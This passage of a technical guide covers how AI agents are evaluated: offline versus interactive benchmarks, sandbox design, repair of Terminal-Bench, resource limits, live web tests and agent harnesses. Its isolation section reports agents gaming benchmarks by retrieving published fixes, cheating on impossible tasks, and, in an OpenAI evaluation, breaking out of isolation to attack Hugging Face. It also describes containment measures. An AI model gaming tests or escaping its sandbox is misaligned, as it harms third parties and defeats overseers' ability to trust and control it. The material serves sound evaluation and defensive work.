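The proof's assumptions are demanding. It assumes that an agent succeeds if it takes only valid actions, but such an agent can still fail because it runs out of steps or the website goes down. It also assumes that the recorded action is always valid, which is not true of AndroidControl's uncorrected labels. Finally, it assumes that the agent never reaches a state absent from the recordings. This is unlikely to hold when *η* is positive, since valid but unrecorded actions often lead to unrecorded screens.

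The definition of *C* also causes a problem. Yang and colleagues count the agent's history as part of the state, so a state from step 3 cannot reappear at step 7. In a dataset of 10-step tasks, the states from any one step make up only a tenth of the data. Even an agent that copied the demonstrators perfectly would therefore have a *C* of 10, and the bound in the example would fall below zero. The same proof works if *C* instead compares the agent's visits over the whole run with the recorded data. *C* = 1 then describes an agent that visits states in the same proportions as the demonstrators. The figures of 0.80 and 0.60 make sense only under this second definition.

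Even then, a tester can't calculate the bound from an offline test, because finding *η* requires someone to judge the unrecorded actions and finding *C* requires letting the agent act. The bound also ignores recovery, so an agent's real success rate may be much higher. It is most useful for explaining when to expect offline scores to mislead: when tasks are long, when agents leave the recorded path, and when the agents being compared differ in how often they choose valid but unrecorded actions.

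### How closely the scores track each other

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely offline and interactive scores are related. During training, they saved many versions of two GUI-Libra models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored each version offline on AndroidControl's high-level tasks and interactively in AndroidWorld, which runs real apps on simulated phones and checks the final state with code. Across all versions, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

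The correlation between the two tests depended heavily on the training method. The models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and gets a reward for good ones, in this case mostly for matching the recorded action. Some training runs added a penalty that grew as the model's choices drifted from those of the model it started from. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. In the runs without the penalty, the two tests also ranked the versions too differently for their agreement to be statistically significant.

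In the runs without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while success in AndroidWorld fell. Step accuracy on the AndroidControl test also fell, so checking it would have given a developer some warning, which the reward alone would not. The result fits the theory, since a model that drifts from its starting point is more likely to reach unrecorded states and to change how often it picks uncredited actions. But the versions come from a few training runs of related models, so the correlations mostly show how well offline scores follow one developer's progress, and are weaker evidence of how well those scores compare different developers' models.

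In a small test of that kind, Qu and colleagues compared six models' average step accuracy on five sets of phone recordings with their success in AndroidWorld. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models, was 0.66, but with only six models a value that high could easily arise by chance. Comparing two models by step accuracy can be very misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 56.7% of the recorded steps, slightly more than the 54.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B in its reasoning mode, but it completed 13% of the AndroidWorld tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B completed 52%.

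Interactive scores also vary for the same model. Qu and colleagues list a score of 47.6% on AndroidWorld for Qwen3-VL-8B, while Yang and colleagues got 30.4%, or 39.1% when they added a module that summarized each step. Some of the disagreement between offline and interactive scores may therefore come from the agent harness.

Offline tests can also lead developers to choose the wrong settings. Yang and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model, trained only on demonstrations, with and without writing out its reasoning before acting. Without the reasoning, its step accuracy on Mind2Web rose from 32.0% to 37.1%, but its success rate in AndroidWorld fell from 13.0% to 8.7%, or from about 15 tasks to 10.

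Qu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their tests, reasoning led models to try a wider range of actions, which helped on steps where they had been unreliable and hurt on steps they usually got right. Reasoning lowered the score when models had one attempt per step but raised it when they had eight. If a test accepts only the recorded action, a model gets no credit for finding another good one.

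OpenCUA's results are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues built an offline test called AgentNetBench from their desktop recordings, and its scores tracked success in interactive tests that stopped agents after 15 steps. The low limit probably helped, because it leaves agents few steps in which to reach unrecorded states or recover from mistakes. The agreement is less certain to hold in longer runs, such as the runs of up to 100 steps in which the team's largest model achieved its main result, 45.0% on a set of desktop tasks called OSWorld-Verified.

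Because this evidence is mixed, Sager and colleagues recommend reporting both step accuracy and success on the real sites where possible, and recording the date of the live test. Some developers already run both kinds of test. For *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded over a million steps in 100 popular Chinese apps for training and offline tests, and also connected their agent to real Android phones in a data center.

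### Repairs to recorded tests

Unlike Mind2Web, AgentNetBench accepts several correct actions at each step. In the bound, this moves probability from *η* to *M*. In the worked example, a test that accepted every valid action would show a score of 0.98 instead of 0.90, and nobody would have to estimate the difference. For the airline, the grader would accept opening either the reservation or the customer's profile first. However, the tester has to find the alternatives, and any that are missing still count as mistakes. The next screen also comes from the recording, even if the agent chose a different valid action.

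Task graphs merge several demonstrations of the same task. Each point is a screen, and each arrow is an action that leads from one screen to another. If one staff member opens the profile first and another opens the reservation first, the graph contains both routes and the screen where they meet. An agent can then start on one person's route and finish on another's.

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such graphs in *ElderBench*, a test based on 249 requests collected from older adults in China. They tested 130 requests on live apps and 119 offline. The offline tasks involve five apps for payments, messages, taxis, shopping and travel, where live runs would raise privacy problems or depend on conditions that change daily. An agent passes an offline task if it reaches the end of the graph by any recorded route.

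A task graph makes offline testing partly interactive, because the agent's choice affects which screen it sees next. But the agent can only reach screens that somebody recorded. If the demonstrators made no mistakes, the graph contains none for the agent to recover from, so a tester who wants to measure recovery would have to record some mistakes on purpose, along with the steps that correct them.

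Qu and colleagues propose semi-online evaluation, which keeps the recorded screens but changes the history the agent sees at each step. When the agent's action matches the recording, the test adds the agent's own version of that step, including its reasoning, to the history. Otherwise, it adds the recorded step. An agent that stays on the recorded path therefore builds up almost the same history it would have in a real run.

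Qu and colleagues list average step accuracy with both kinds of history for nine models, and eight scored higher with the repaired history. Qwen3-VL-4B without its reasoning mode rose from 59.4% to 63.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less than 0.1 points. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fell from 56.7% to 55.9%. In a further experiment with another model, GUI-Owl-7B, accuracy rose with the share of the history that came from the model's own correct steps, and the most recent steps had the largest effect.

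The comparison with AndroidWorld matters more than the higher scores, which are not necessarily more accurate. The rank correlation across the six models rose from 0.66 to 0.77, but only because Qwen3-VL-4B in its reasoning mode moved above Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which it beats easily in AndroidWorld. The change is in the right direction, but one swap among six models is weak evidence. Qu and colleagues describe the method as an approximation, not a substitute for interactive tests. It still assumes that the agent stays on the recorded path and gives no credit for other routes.

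The simplest fix is to correct the recordings. Yang and colleagues corrected wrong labels in AndroidControl. They also rewrote the action histories in a version of Mind2Web, which had described earlier steps in symbols that no real user would write. These corrections remove errors from the data, but they don't address the limits of recording only one route per task.

### Skills with one right answer

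These limits matter much less when the skill takes one step and has one right answer, such as locating a button. The agent gets a screenshot and a description of the target, and the grader checks whether its click lands inside the target's outline. There are no later steps to go wrong, and there is hardly ever a second valid answer. In the bound, *H* is 1 and *η* is 0, so the guarantee becomes *J* ≥ 1 − *C* · (1 − *M*). If the test screens resemble the ones the agent will meet, offline accuracy is the success rate.

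Yang and colleagues tested this case by training two models to locate screen elements and tracking their scores on the benchmarks ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. The screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro have a much higher resolution than the training images. Both scores rose and then leveled off, without the collapse seen on longer tasks. When training did not include the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.98. Because both tests are offline, this shows that the skill carries over to unfamiliar screens, but not that better clicking leads to more finished tasks. When the team added 20,000 locating exercises to the training of a 4-billion-parameter GUI-Libra model, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 54.3% to 61.4%, but its step accuracy on Mind2Web fell from 49.1% to 43.9%.

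AndroidControl shows a similar contrast between its two types of instruction. The 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra model matched 88.9% of steps when the instruction described the next action, and 64.3% when it gave only the overall goal. The gap exists partly because planning is hard, and probably also because a goal leaves more than one reasonable next action.

Offline tests are also good for finding the weak part of an agent. Zheng and colleagues had people read SeeAct's written plans and pick the page elements it meant. On one set of 30 tasks, this raised step accuracy from 39.1% to 61.9%. The agent often planned the right step but could not find the right element. Recordings were enough to show this because every version of the agent ran on the same pages.

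The same reasoning applies to forming a function call, the structured request with which an agent uses a tool. Suppose the airline's test gives the agent a booking number, a new flight and a payment card, and tells it to make the change. Only one call to the editing tool is right, apart from harmless differences such as field order. Code can compare each field with the recorded call and report whether the agent chose the wrong tool, left out the card or mistyped the flight number. If the test instead gives the agent the customer's message and asks what to do next, the agent could reasonably look up the booking, search for flights or ask a question, so a single recorded answer is not enough to grade its response.

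## Building an environment the agent can act in

Recordings can't show whether an agent finishes a job or recovers from its own mistakes. To test that, the airline needs an environment that responds to the agent, either a copy of its booking system or its real website. Li and colleagues argue for a copy because acting in the real world costs money, can do harm, may expose private data, and is impossible to repeat exactly. However, copies cover fewer situations than real services.

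### Steps for building a sandbox

1. Package the starting state. The airline puts the database, the booking code and the agent's tools into a container image, a file from which any suitable machine can start an identical copy. The image should also fix the date, because a customer who asks to fly "tomorrow" needs a flight that exists.
2. Reset everything before each run. If one run books the last seat on a flight, the next agent will find it full. Starting a new container is safer than undoing the changes, because an undo script covers only the changes its writer expected. The agent's memory needs a reset too. *WebChallenger* describes a web agent that explores every site before the test, and *WebChallenger* (2026) returns its memory to the same saved state between tasks.
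3. Isolate each run from the other runs and from the internet. Every run gets its own database, and the answers and test files stay out of reach until the agent has stopped.
4. Fix the versions of all software, including any packages that a task downloads while it runs. Give each release of the environment a number and publish it with the scores.
5. Set limits on time, memory, processors and disk space, and enforce them in the same way for every agent.
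6. Run the reference solution through the grader on the machines that will run the real test, and repeat this regularly, since a task that worked in March may fail in June.

### WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench

WebArena places many tasks in one shared world of six simulated websites, which take up more than 100 gigabytes of disk space, according to *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024). This allows tasks that cross several sites, such as planning a museum route and saving it in a code repository. But one agent's posts and purchases remain for the next agent until someone resets the sites. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a study of how web agents choose their next action, used fresh sites for every run of its 174 WebArena tasks. *OpAgent* (2026) reports that the agent it describes led the WebArena leaderboard in January 2026, completing 71.6% of the tasks.

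OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer to operate. The computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which the tester can restore to a saved state before each run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, tests of computer use typically run in virtual machines and tests of coding in containers. Some OSWorld tasks also send the agent to public websites, which the tester does not control, and this is why the Chrome tasks in the 2025 checklist audit broke.

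In July 2026, Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results, listed top scores of 85.4% on OSWorld and 62.6% on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. The two scores are not directly comparable because OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished tasks (*CUAWright*, 2026).

Terminal-Bench gives every task its own container. A task consists of an instruction, a container image, a reference solution, tests that run after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. Nothing carries over between tasks, and maintainers can repair one task without changing the others. This design would suit the airline, whose database is small enough to copy for every run.

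### Isolation as a safety requirement

Poor isolation can inflate scores. SWE-bench Pro is a set of real programming problems whose fixes are often available online or in a project's version history. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that in 63% of its successful runs on this benchmark, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

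Runs in which the agent retrieved the fix made up about 55 points of the Opus score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the agent couldn't retrieve it. The model could apparently solve most of those problems unaided. Some of the drop may also have come from losing access to documentation that the agent had good reason to look up.

Isolation also protects people outside the test. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents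 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening.

METR found that most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so checking reference solutions is a safety measure as well as a way to get accurate scores.

Testers should assume that a capable agent may try to get out of its sandbox. The sandbox should block all outgoing connections except those a task needs, and it should contain no passwords or keys that work anywhere else. Someone should watch the runs as they happen and be able to stop all of them, using logs and controls that the agents can't reach. Before the first real run, testers should try to contact an outside website and another run from inside the sandbox, and confirm both attempts fail.

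An airline's service agent is much less likely to attack a system than an agent built to find security holes, but it could still do damage by accident. If the copied booking system can reach the real payment service or mail server, a test run could charge a card or tell a passenger that a flight has moved.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 began with unusually thorough checks. People reviewed the tasks, language models audited them, and testers looked for exploits. But within months, its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of agents and human maintainers repaired the benchmark and released it as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

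Of the 89 tasks, 28 needed repair. Earlier audits and user reports had identified about half of these, and the new audit found the other 14. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because some tasks had several defects.

| Defect | Tasks | What went wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 (57%) | The tests enforce an unstated rule or reject correct work | Make the tests accept any solution that follows the instructions |
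| Drift | 12 (43%) | A package, public service or web page changed after release | Remove the dependency or fix its version |
| Environment and resource problems | 8 (29%) | A correct solution runs out of time, memory or disk space | Raise the limit |

The audit worked as follows.

1. One agent collected the task's files, logs of earlier runs and user reports, without judging them.
2. A second agent, the auditor, labeled the task as sound or as having one of the three kinds of defect. It pointed to the fault and proposed a repair.
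3. A third agent challenged the label, ran the reference solution, and checked that the repair addressed the cause.
4. A human maintainer decided whether to accept the repair. The agents could not change the benchmark themselves.

Buchanan and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the choice of auditor by comparing auditors using Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, agreed on the type of defect with a κ of 0.80. Cheaper models were fairly consistent about whether a task had any defect, and the best-matched pair agreed on 79 of the 89 tasks (κ = 0.77). But these models often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, with a κ between 0.21 and 0.41.

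Drift is the easiest defect to detect without a model's judgment. In Terminal-Bench, every case of drift broke the reference solution, so rerunning the reference solutions was enough to find them all.

The audit flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of repairs, and missed 8 others on the list. That gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy because it had helped to produce the list. A fairer test used 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks, and people reviewed all of them. The audit flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12. The audit missed a wrong reference answer, a grader whose results varied at random, and a question with two plausible answers. Finding these problems takes subject knowledge and repeated runs as well as careful reading.

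When a task's instructions and tests disagree, the maintainer has to decide which to change. An earlier repaired version from the company Z.ai mostly changed the instructions to match the tests. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests, because telling the agent exactly what the grader expects can give away part of the solution. They made an exception for the query-optimize task, whose tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte. The instructions had not mentioned this requirement, so they added it.

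For resource problems, they set the limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests used. If these used 4 gigabytes of memory, for example, the limit must be at least 6. This margin keeps a correct solution from failing because of a brief spike in memory use. Choosing the best limit for each task would take many more runs and more subjective decisions.

### What the repairs did to the scores

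Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The line that best fits the results is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 would typically score about 54% on version 2.1. Some agents gained more than 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code finished over 7 points above the line and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that they rarely solved in either version.

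Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates. In one of them, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair, because the original tests had been rejecting valid solutions. Other repairs lowered scores. In the task overfull-hbox, a faulty setup had left the grader without a correct answer for comparison, so it passed some wrong work. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

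The rank correlation between versions 2.0 and 2.1 was 0.958, so both would separate strong agents from weak ones in much the same way. They might still lead to different choices between closely ranked agents, or to different claims about the share of terminal work an agent could do.

Terminal-Bench is probably not unusually bad. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are also broken. If many of those tasks reject correct work, the 87.1% that Opus 4.8 Max scored with access to the fixes was suspiciously high.

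### How memory limits change a score

A sound task can still give different scores on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended memory, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

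Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to none.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that let agents use methods that had been impossible. In the task bn-fit-modify, some models start by installing many data science packages, which can use up the memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A strict memory limit favors the second approach, so the choice of limit can decide which model wins.

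Anthropic recommends that each task specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that agents score about the same at either. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

This is compatible with the 1.5× margin in version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues start from what the reference solution uses and make sure a correct solution fits, while Anthropic measures how much slack a tester can add to the recommended amount before the tasks become easier.

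The effect of memory varies between benchmarks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, increasing memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of any lead below 3 points unless the test conditions were documented and matched.

Time limits matter too, as the comparison of Codex and Terminus-2 showed. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues also had to exclude about 27% of recorded runs from their analysis of failures because of problems outside the agent, such as a crashed sandbox or an interrupted connection to the model. Testers should count such runs separately and say how many there were. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

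### What live websites add and cost

Live sites contain many features that copies leave out. Akkil and colleagues mention complicated date pickers, pages that keep loading as the visitor scrolls, pop-up windows, and content embedded from other sites. A live test can also cover far more sites than the six in WebArena.

The sites change, though, so someone has to keep the tasks up to date. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that 96 of 780 Mind2Web tasks (12%) had completely expired about a year after the dataset's release. Xue and colleagues later reported a much higher figure, 47%, partly because they also counted tasks whose recorded solution was out of date, and partly because Pan and colleagues had first removed tasks that mentioned dates or times.

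Pan and colleagues recorded a working route through each of the 542 tasks in their live test. Software regularly replays the routes and reports any that fail. In three months the team fixed 18 tasks, each with about half the human effort that the original labeling had taken.

Websites also block agents. Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary sometimes show CAPTCHAs or refuse access. Some testers count a blocked run as a failure, and others don't say how they count it. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection, which makes the test practical but means the score applies only to sites that let agents in.

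Finally, live actions can affect real people. *ClawBench* has 153 tasks, such as making purchases and applying for jobs, and its software intercepts the final submission so that nothing is bought or sent. This also means the tester can't learn whether the site would have accepted the form. In the first results, the best of seven leading models completed 33.3% of the tasks.

### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built their live test, Online-Mind2Web, because they doubted the high scores developers were reporting on an older test, WebVoyager. WebVoyager covers just 15 websites, and a language model generated many of its tasks. To see how hard the tasks were, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results, without doing anything else on the site. It completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

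The 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web consist of 167 from the original Mind2Web, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from the live test by Pan and colleagues, and 75 new ones. Xue and colleagues graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needed: up to 5 for the 83 easy tasks, 6 to 10 for the 143 medium ones, and at least 11 for the 74 hard ones. Each run starts on a given website, and the agent is told not to use Google.

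The WebVoyager figures below come from a comparison by Akkil and colleagues. Most of the agents they tested did far worse than their developers had reported on WebVoyager.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people | Online-Mind2Web, judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
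| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Not listed | 56.3% | 47.3% |

Harder tasks explain only part of the drop, because the ban on Google also removed a shortcut and the judging differed. To score Browser Use on WebVoyager, its developers had a model judge the runs, then had people recheck only those the model had not passed, which could raise the score but never lower it.

The last column comes from WebJudge, an automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed. A model first lists the requirements in the task, such as a location and a minimum rating. It then describes every screenshot and keeps those most relevant to the task. Finally, it uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether the run succeeded. It does not read the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes report success that the screenshots contradict.

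WebJudge, using o4-mini, agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from the human-judged ones by only 3.8 points on average, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. However, the errors vary by agent. Operator led Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 5 points when people judged the runs and by 11 points when WebJudge did. WebJudge is accurate enough to track large improvements during development, but not to separate two agents a few points apart.

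### Standard rules for live runs

Emergence WebVoyager (Akkil et al., 2026) aims to make live runs comparable. Two people checked all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the team compared how developers had run them. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed. Developers had moved these dates forward in different ways, which changes the difficulty because an agent may have to click through more months in a calendar. One team had dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely hard. Another had changed a request for a five-star recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars.

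The new version has 535 tasks and a set of rules.

- Each task names the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
- A script fills in dates at a set distance from the day of the test.
- Testers should connect from the United States, record a video of each run and log its duration.
- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task needs.
- Testers may repeat a run only if something outside the agent went wrong, such as a site outage. A bug in the agent counts as a failure.
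- Two people judge each run against written criteria.

The judges agreed on 95.9% of runs. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks. OpenAI had reported 87% on the older version, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the new version replaces some easy tasks and forbids switching to another website. Operator's success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so the average depends heavily on which sites are included.

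High agreement between judges means that the criteria are clear, but a second team might still get a different score a month later, after the sites have changed. Akkil and colleagues tested only one agent and don't report repeating the whole test, so their rules still need to be checked for repeatability.

### Why current live scores disagree

Recent scores on Online-Mind2Web are hard to reconcile. Browser Use claims 97% for its current commercial agent, and OpenAI reported 93.0% for GPT-5.4. Yet *HyWe* (October 2026), a paper on web agents that combine searching with operating websites, lists 74.7% for the newer GPT-5.5. The newer model is unlikely to be 18 points worse at the same tasks, so the agent harness, the judge or the state of the websites probably explains most of the difference.

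Differences between judges are a likely reason that reported scores disagree. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* warns that Browser Use's and OpenAI's scores aren't comparable, because Browser Use built its own judge and OpenAI used a different one based on screenshots. Steel.dev lists one agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%, while Browser Use lists the same agent at 86%.

The two live benchmarks also rank GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 differently. In the published results that *HyWe* collects, GPT-5.5 scores 74.7% on Online-Mind2Web and GPT-5 scores 57.7%, but on WebVoyager GPT-5.5 scores 85.1% and GPT-5 scores 90.6%.

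Having people judge every run would remove one source of disagreement, but it is expensive. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human judging of all 300 runs for $3,500, while Princeton HAL, the website of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, lists a cost of $171 for running GPT-5 on the benchmark.

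## Choosing the agent's interface and harness

The airline could let its agent work through the booking screen that its staff use, a text version of that screen, a command line, or a set of functions for tasks such as searching flights. The interface determines what the agent can observe and do. The airline also has to choose an agent harness. Changing the interface or the harness can shift a model's score by more than the gap between leading models.

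### What each interface tests

| Interface | What it tests | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, with mouse and keyboard | Finding the right control, and following a procedure across many screens | Whether a failure came from poor vision or poor planning | Slow runs with many steps |
| Page structure: a text list of buttons, links and fields | Reading labels and planning | Whether the agent could find a control by sight | Long inputs, and gaps where the page relies on images or unlabeled buttons |
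| Command line | Choosing and combining commands, and reading error messages | Whether the agent could use the product's screens | Strict isolation, because one command can do a lot of damage |
| Direct function calls | Picking a function and filling in its fields | All the work that the function's code does | Someone has to write and maintain the functions |

A function call has a precise meaning, but a programmer must first write the function. Using the screen requires no extra programming and gives agents access to old or closed software that has no other interface. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that agents with both use function calls where suitable ones exist and the screen for everything else. Agents used to be much worse than people at using screens. In OSWorld's first results, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, while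 people completed 72.4%. The top score has since passed 85%.

Interfaces also differ in how clearly they show the agent that something went wrong. A command normally returns an exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded, whereas a screen agent has to work this out from an image. However, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) warns that command-line actions have larger consequences and are harder to undo.

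A tester making a claim about a product should use the interface that the product will use. If the airline's agent will call functions after launch, it would lose points for a skill it won't need in a test that requires it to operate a calendar on a web page. If the claim is about planning or following rules, a simpler interface removes failures unrelated to the claim. These failures can be common. SeeAct completed far more live tasks when people located the page elements for it.

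### The same tasks through two interfaces

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including LibreOffice, Audacity and Chrome. Screen agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. Command-line agents used a library of ready-made commands for each program and were told in their prompts not to edit the output files directly. Both had the same task instructions, starting states and checks on the final state.

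| Model | Screen: tasks passed | Screen: average time | Command line: tasks passed | Command line: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 456 s | 24.3% | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 346 s | 24.3% | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 245 s | 25.2% | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | | 48.2% | 188 s |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | Not tested | | 69.3% | 163 s |

The three models tested both ways had success rates 24 to 35 percentage points lower on the command line, mostly because of flaws in the command library. The original library could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' checks. Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed command-line runs and traced 93.8% of the failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the library, using the graders' code as a guide, and the same model's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They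 treat 69.3% as an upper limit because the repairs targeted the checks used in the test.

The repairs did not help everywhere. The command-line agent stayed at 35.3% on Chrome tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 88.2% using the screen, and it fell from 47.2% to 41.7% on spreadsheet tasks after the repairs. Each interface also suited certain jobs. Command-line agents drew a four-page diagram of a software system by naming each page, shape and connection, whereas the screen agents ran out of steps partway through. The screen agents easily added chapter labels to an audio file, but every command-line agent failed at this task.

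Of 80 failed screen-based runs, 38.7% failed because the agent couldn't find a control. In the rest, the agent took steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped too soon. Spelling out the menus and buttons in the instructions raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, but it cut the average time from 397 to 315 seconds.

*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 343 tasks. Screen agents passed more tasks, but GPT-5.4 took 288 seconds per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622, compared with 141 for Claude Code on the command line. Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from OpenComputer, so this is not independent confirmation of their result.

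*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, a November study (2026), rules out the main alternative explanation by giving both interfaces the same operations. It compares screens with text commands on tasks from four competitions, using Gemini Flash models. The scores differed by less than four points, and the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions. So before a tester concludes that an agent is bad at using an interface, it is worth checking that the interface allows every operation the tasks require. The simplest check is to carry out each reference solution through it.

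### When formatting decides the score

An agent can also choose the right action but fail to express it in the required form. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared agent harness. For database tasks from the AgentBench benchmark, the original harness required GPT-3.5-Turbo to write its actions as text in a fixed format, and many of them failed to parse. The shared harness used structured function calls instead, and the model's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%.

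Other scores fell, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, which dropped from 81.1% to 45.6% on the shop tasks in τ²-bench. On the shop tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%, but in the shared harness GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its function calls or broke their format. Their comparison uses the originally reported benchmark scores, so differences other than the harness may have contributed. Still, a tester who sees an old model overtake a much stronger one should read the logs before believing either ranking.

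The connection between the agent harness and the evaluation harness can cause even larger errors. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 350 real software bugs. In a basic setup, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, a text format in which a wrong line number makes the whole file unusable. The grader could not apply 69.1% of these patches, and the agent solved 19.3% of the bugs. When the agent edited the files and the evaluation harness generated the patch, the same model in the same agent harness solved 71.2%. A high share of answers that the grader can't read suggests that the test is measuring formatting.

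### One shared harness or the best one for each model

Testing models in a shared harness removes one possible cause of a difference in scores, and it prevents a developer from raising its model's rank by working more on the harness. The scores then support the claim that one model does better than another *in that harness*. Testers usually pick a simple or independent harness. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the open-source OpenCode because Claude Code and Codex come from companies that build them alongside their own models, so those harnesses might favor those models.

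The weakness of this policy is that the same harness doesn't suit all models equally well. A harness designed for short replies puts a model that writes long ones at a disadvantage, as may have happened to GPT-4o. A shared harness also leaves out combinations that buyers would use, such as Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex.

If each model uses the harness that suits it best, the results compare complete systems, not the models alone. The comparison is unfair if a tester tries ten harnesses with one model and two with another, because the first model has more chances of a lucky result. The tester should try the same number with each model, choose the best on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Zheng and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites a harness automatically. It improved the scores of a harness called GenericAgent with all three models they tested,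 but it had learned from the same tasks that they used for the final score, so they warn against comparing it with the other harnesses.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept a shared harness as one valid design and propose testing every model in every harness as another. Suppose the airline tests two models in two harnesses and gets these made-up success rates.

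| | Harness X | Harness Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 64% | 62% | 63% |
| Harness's average | 62% | 66% | 64% |

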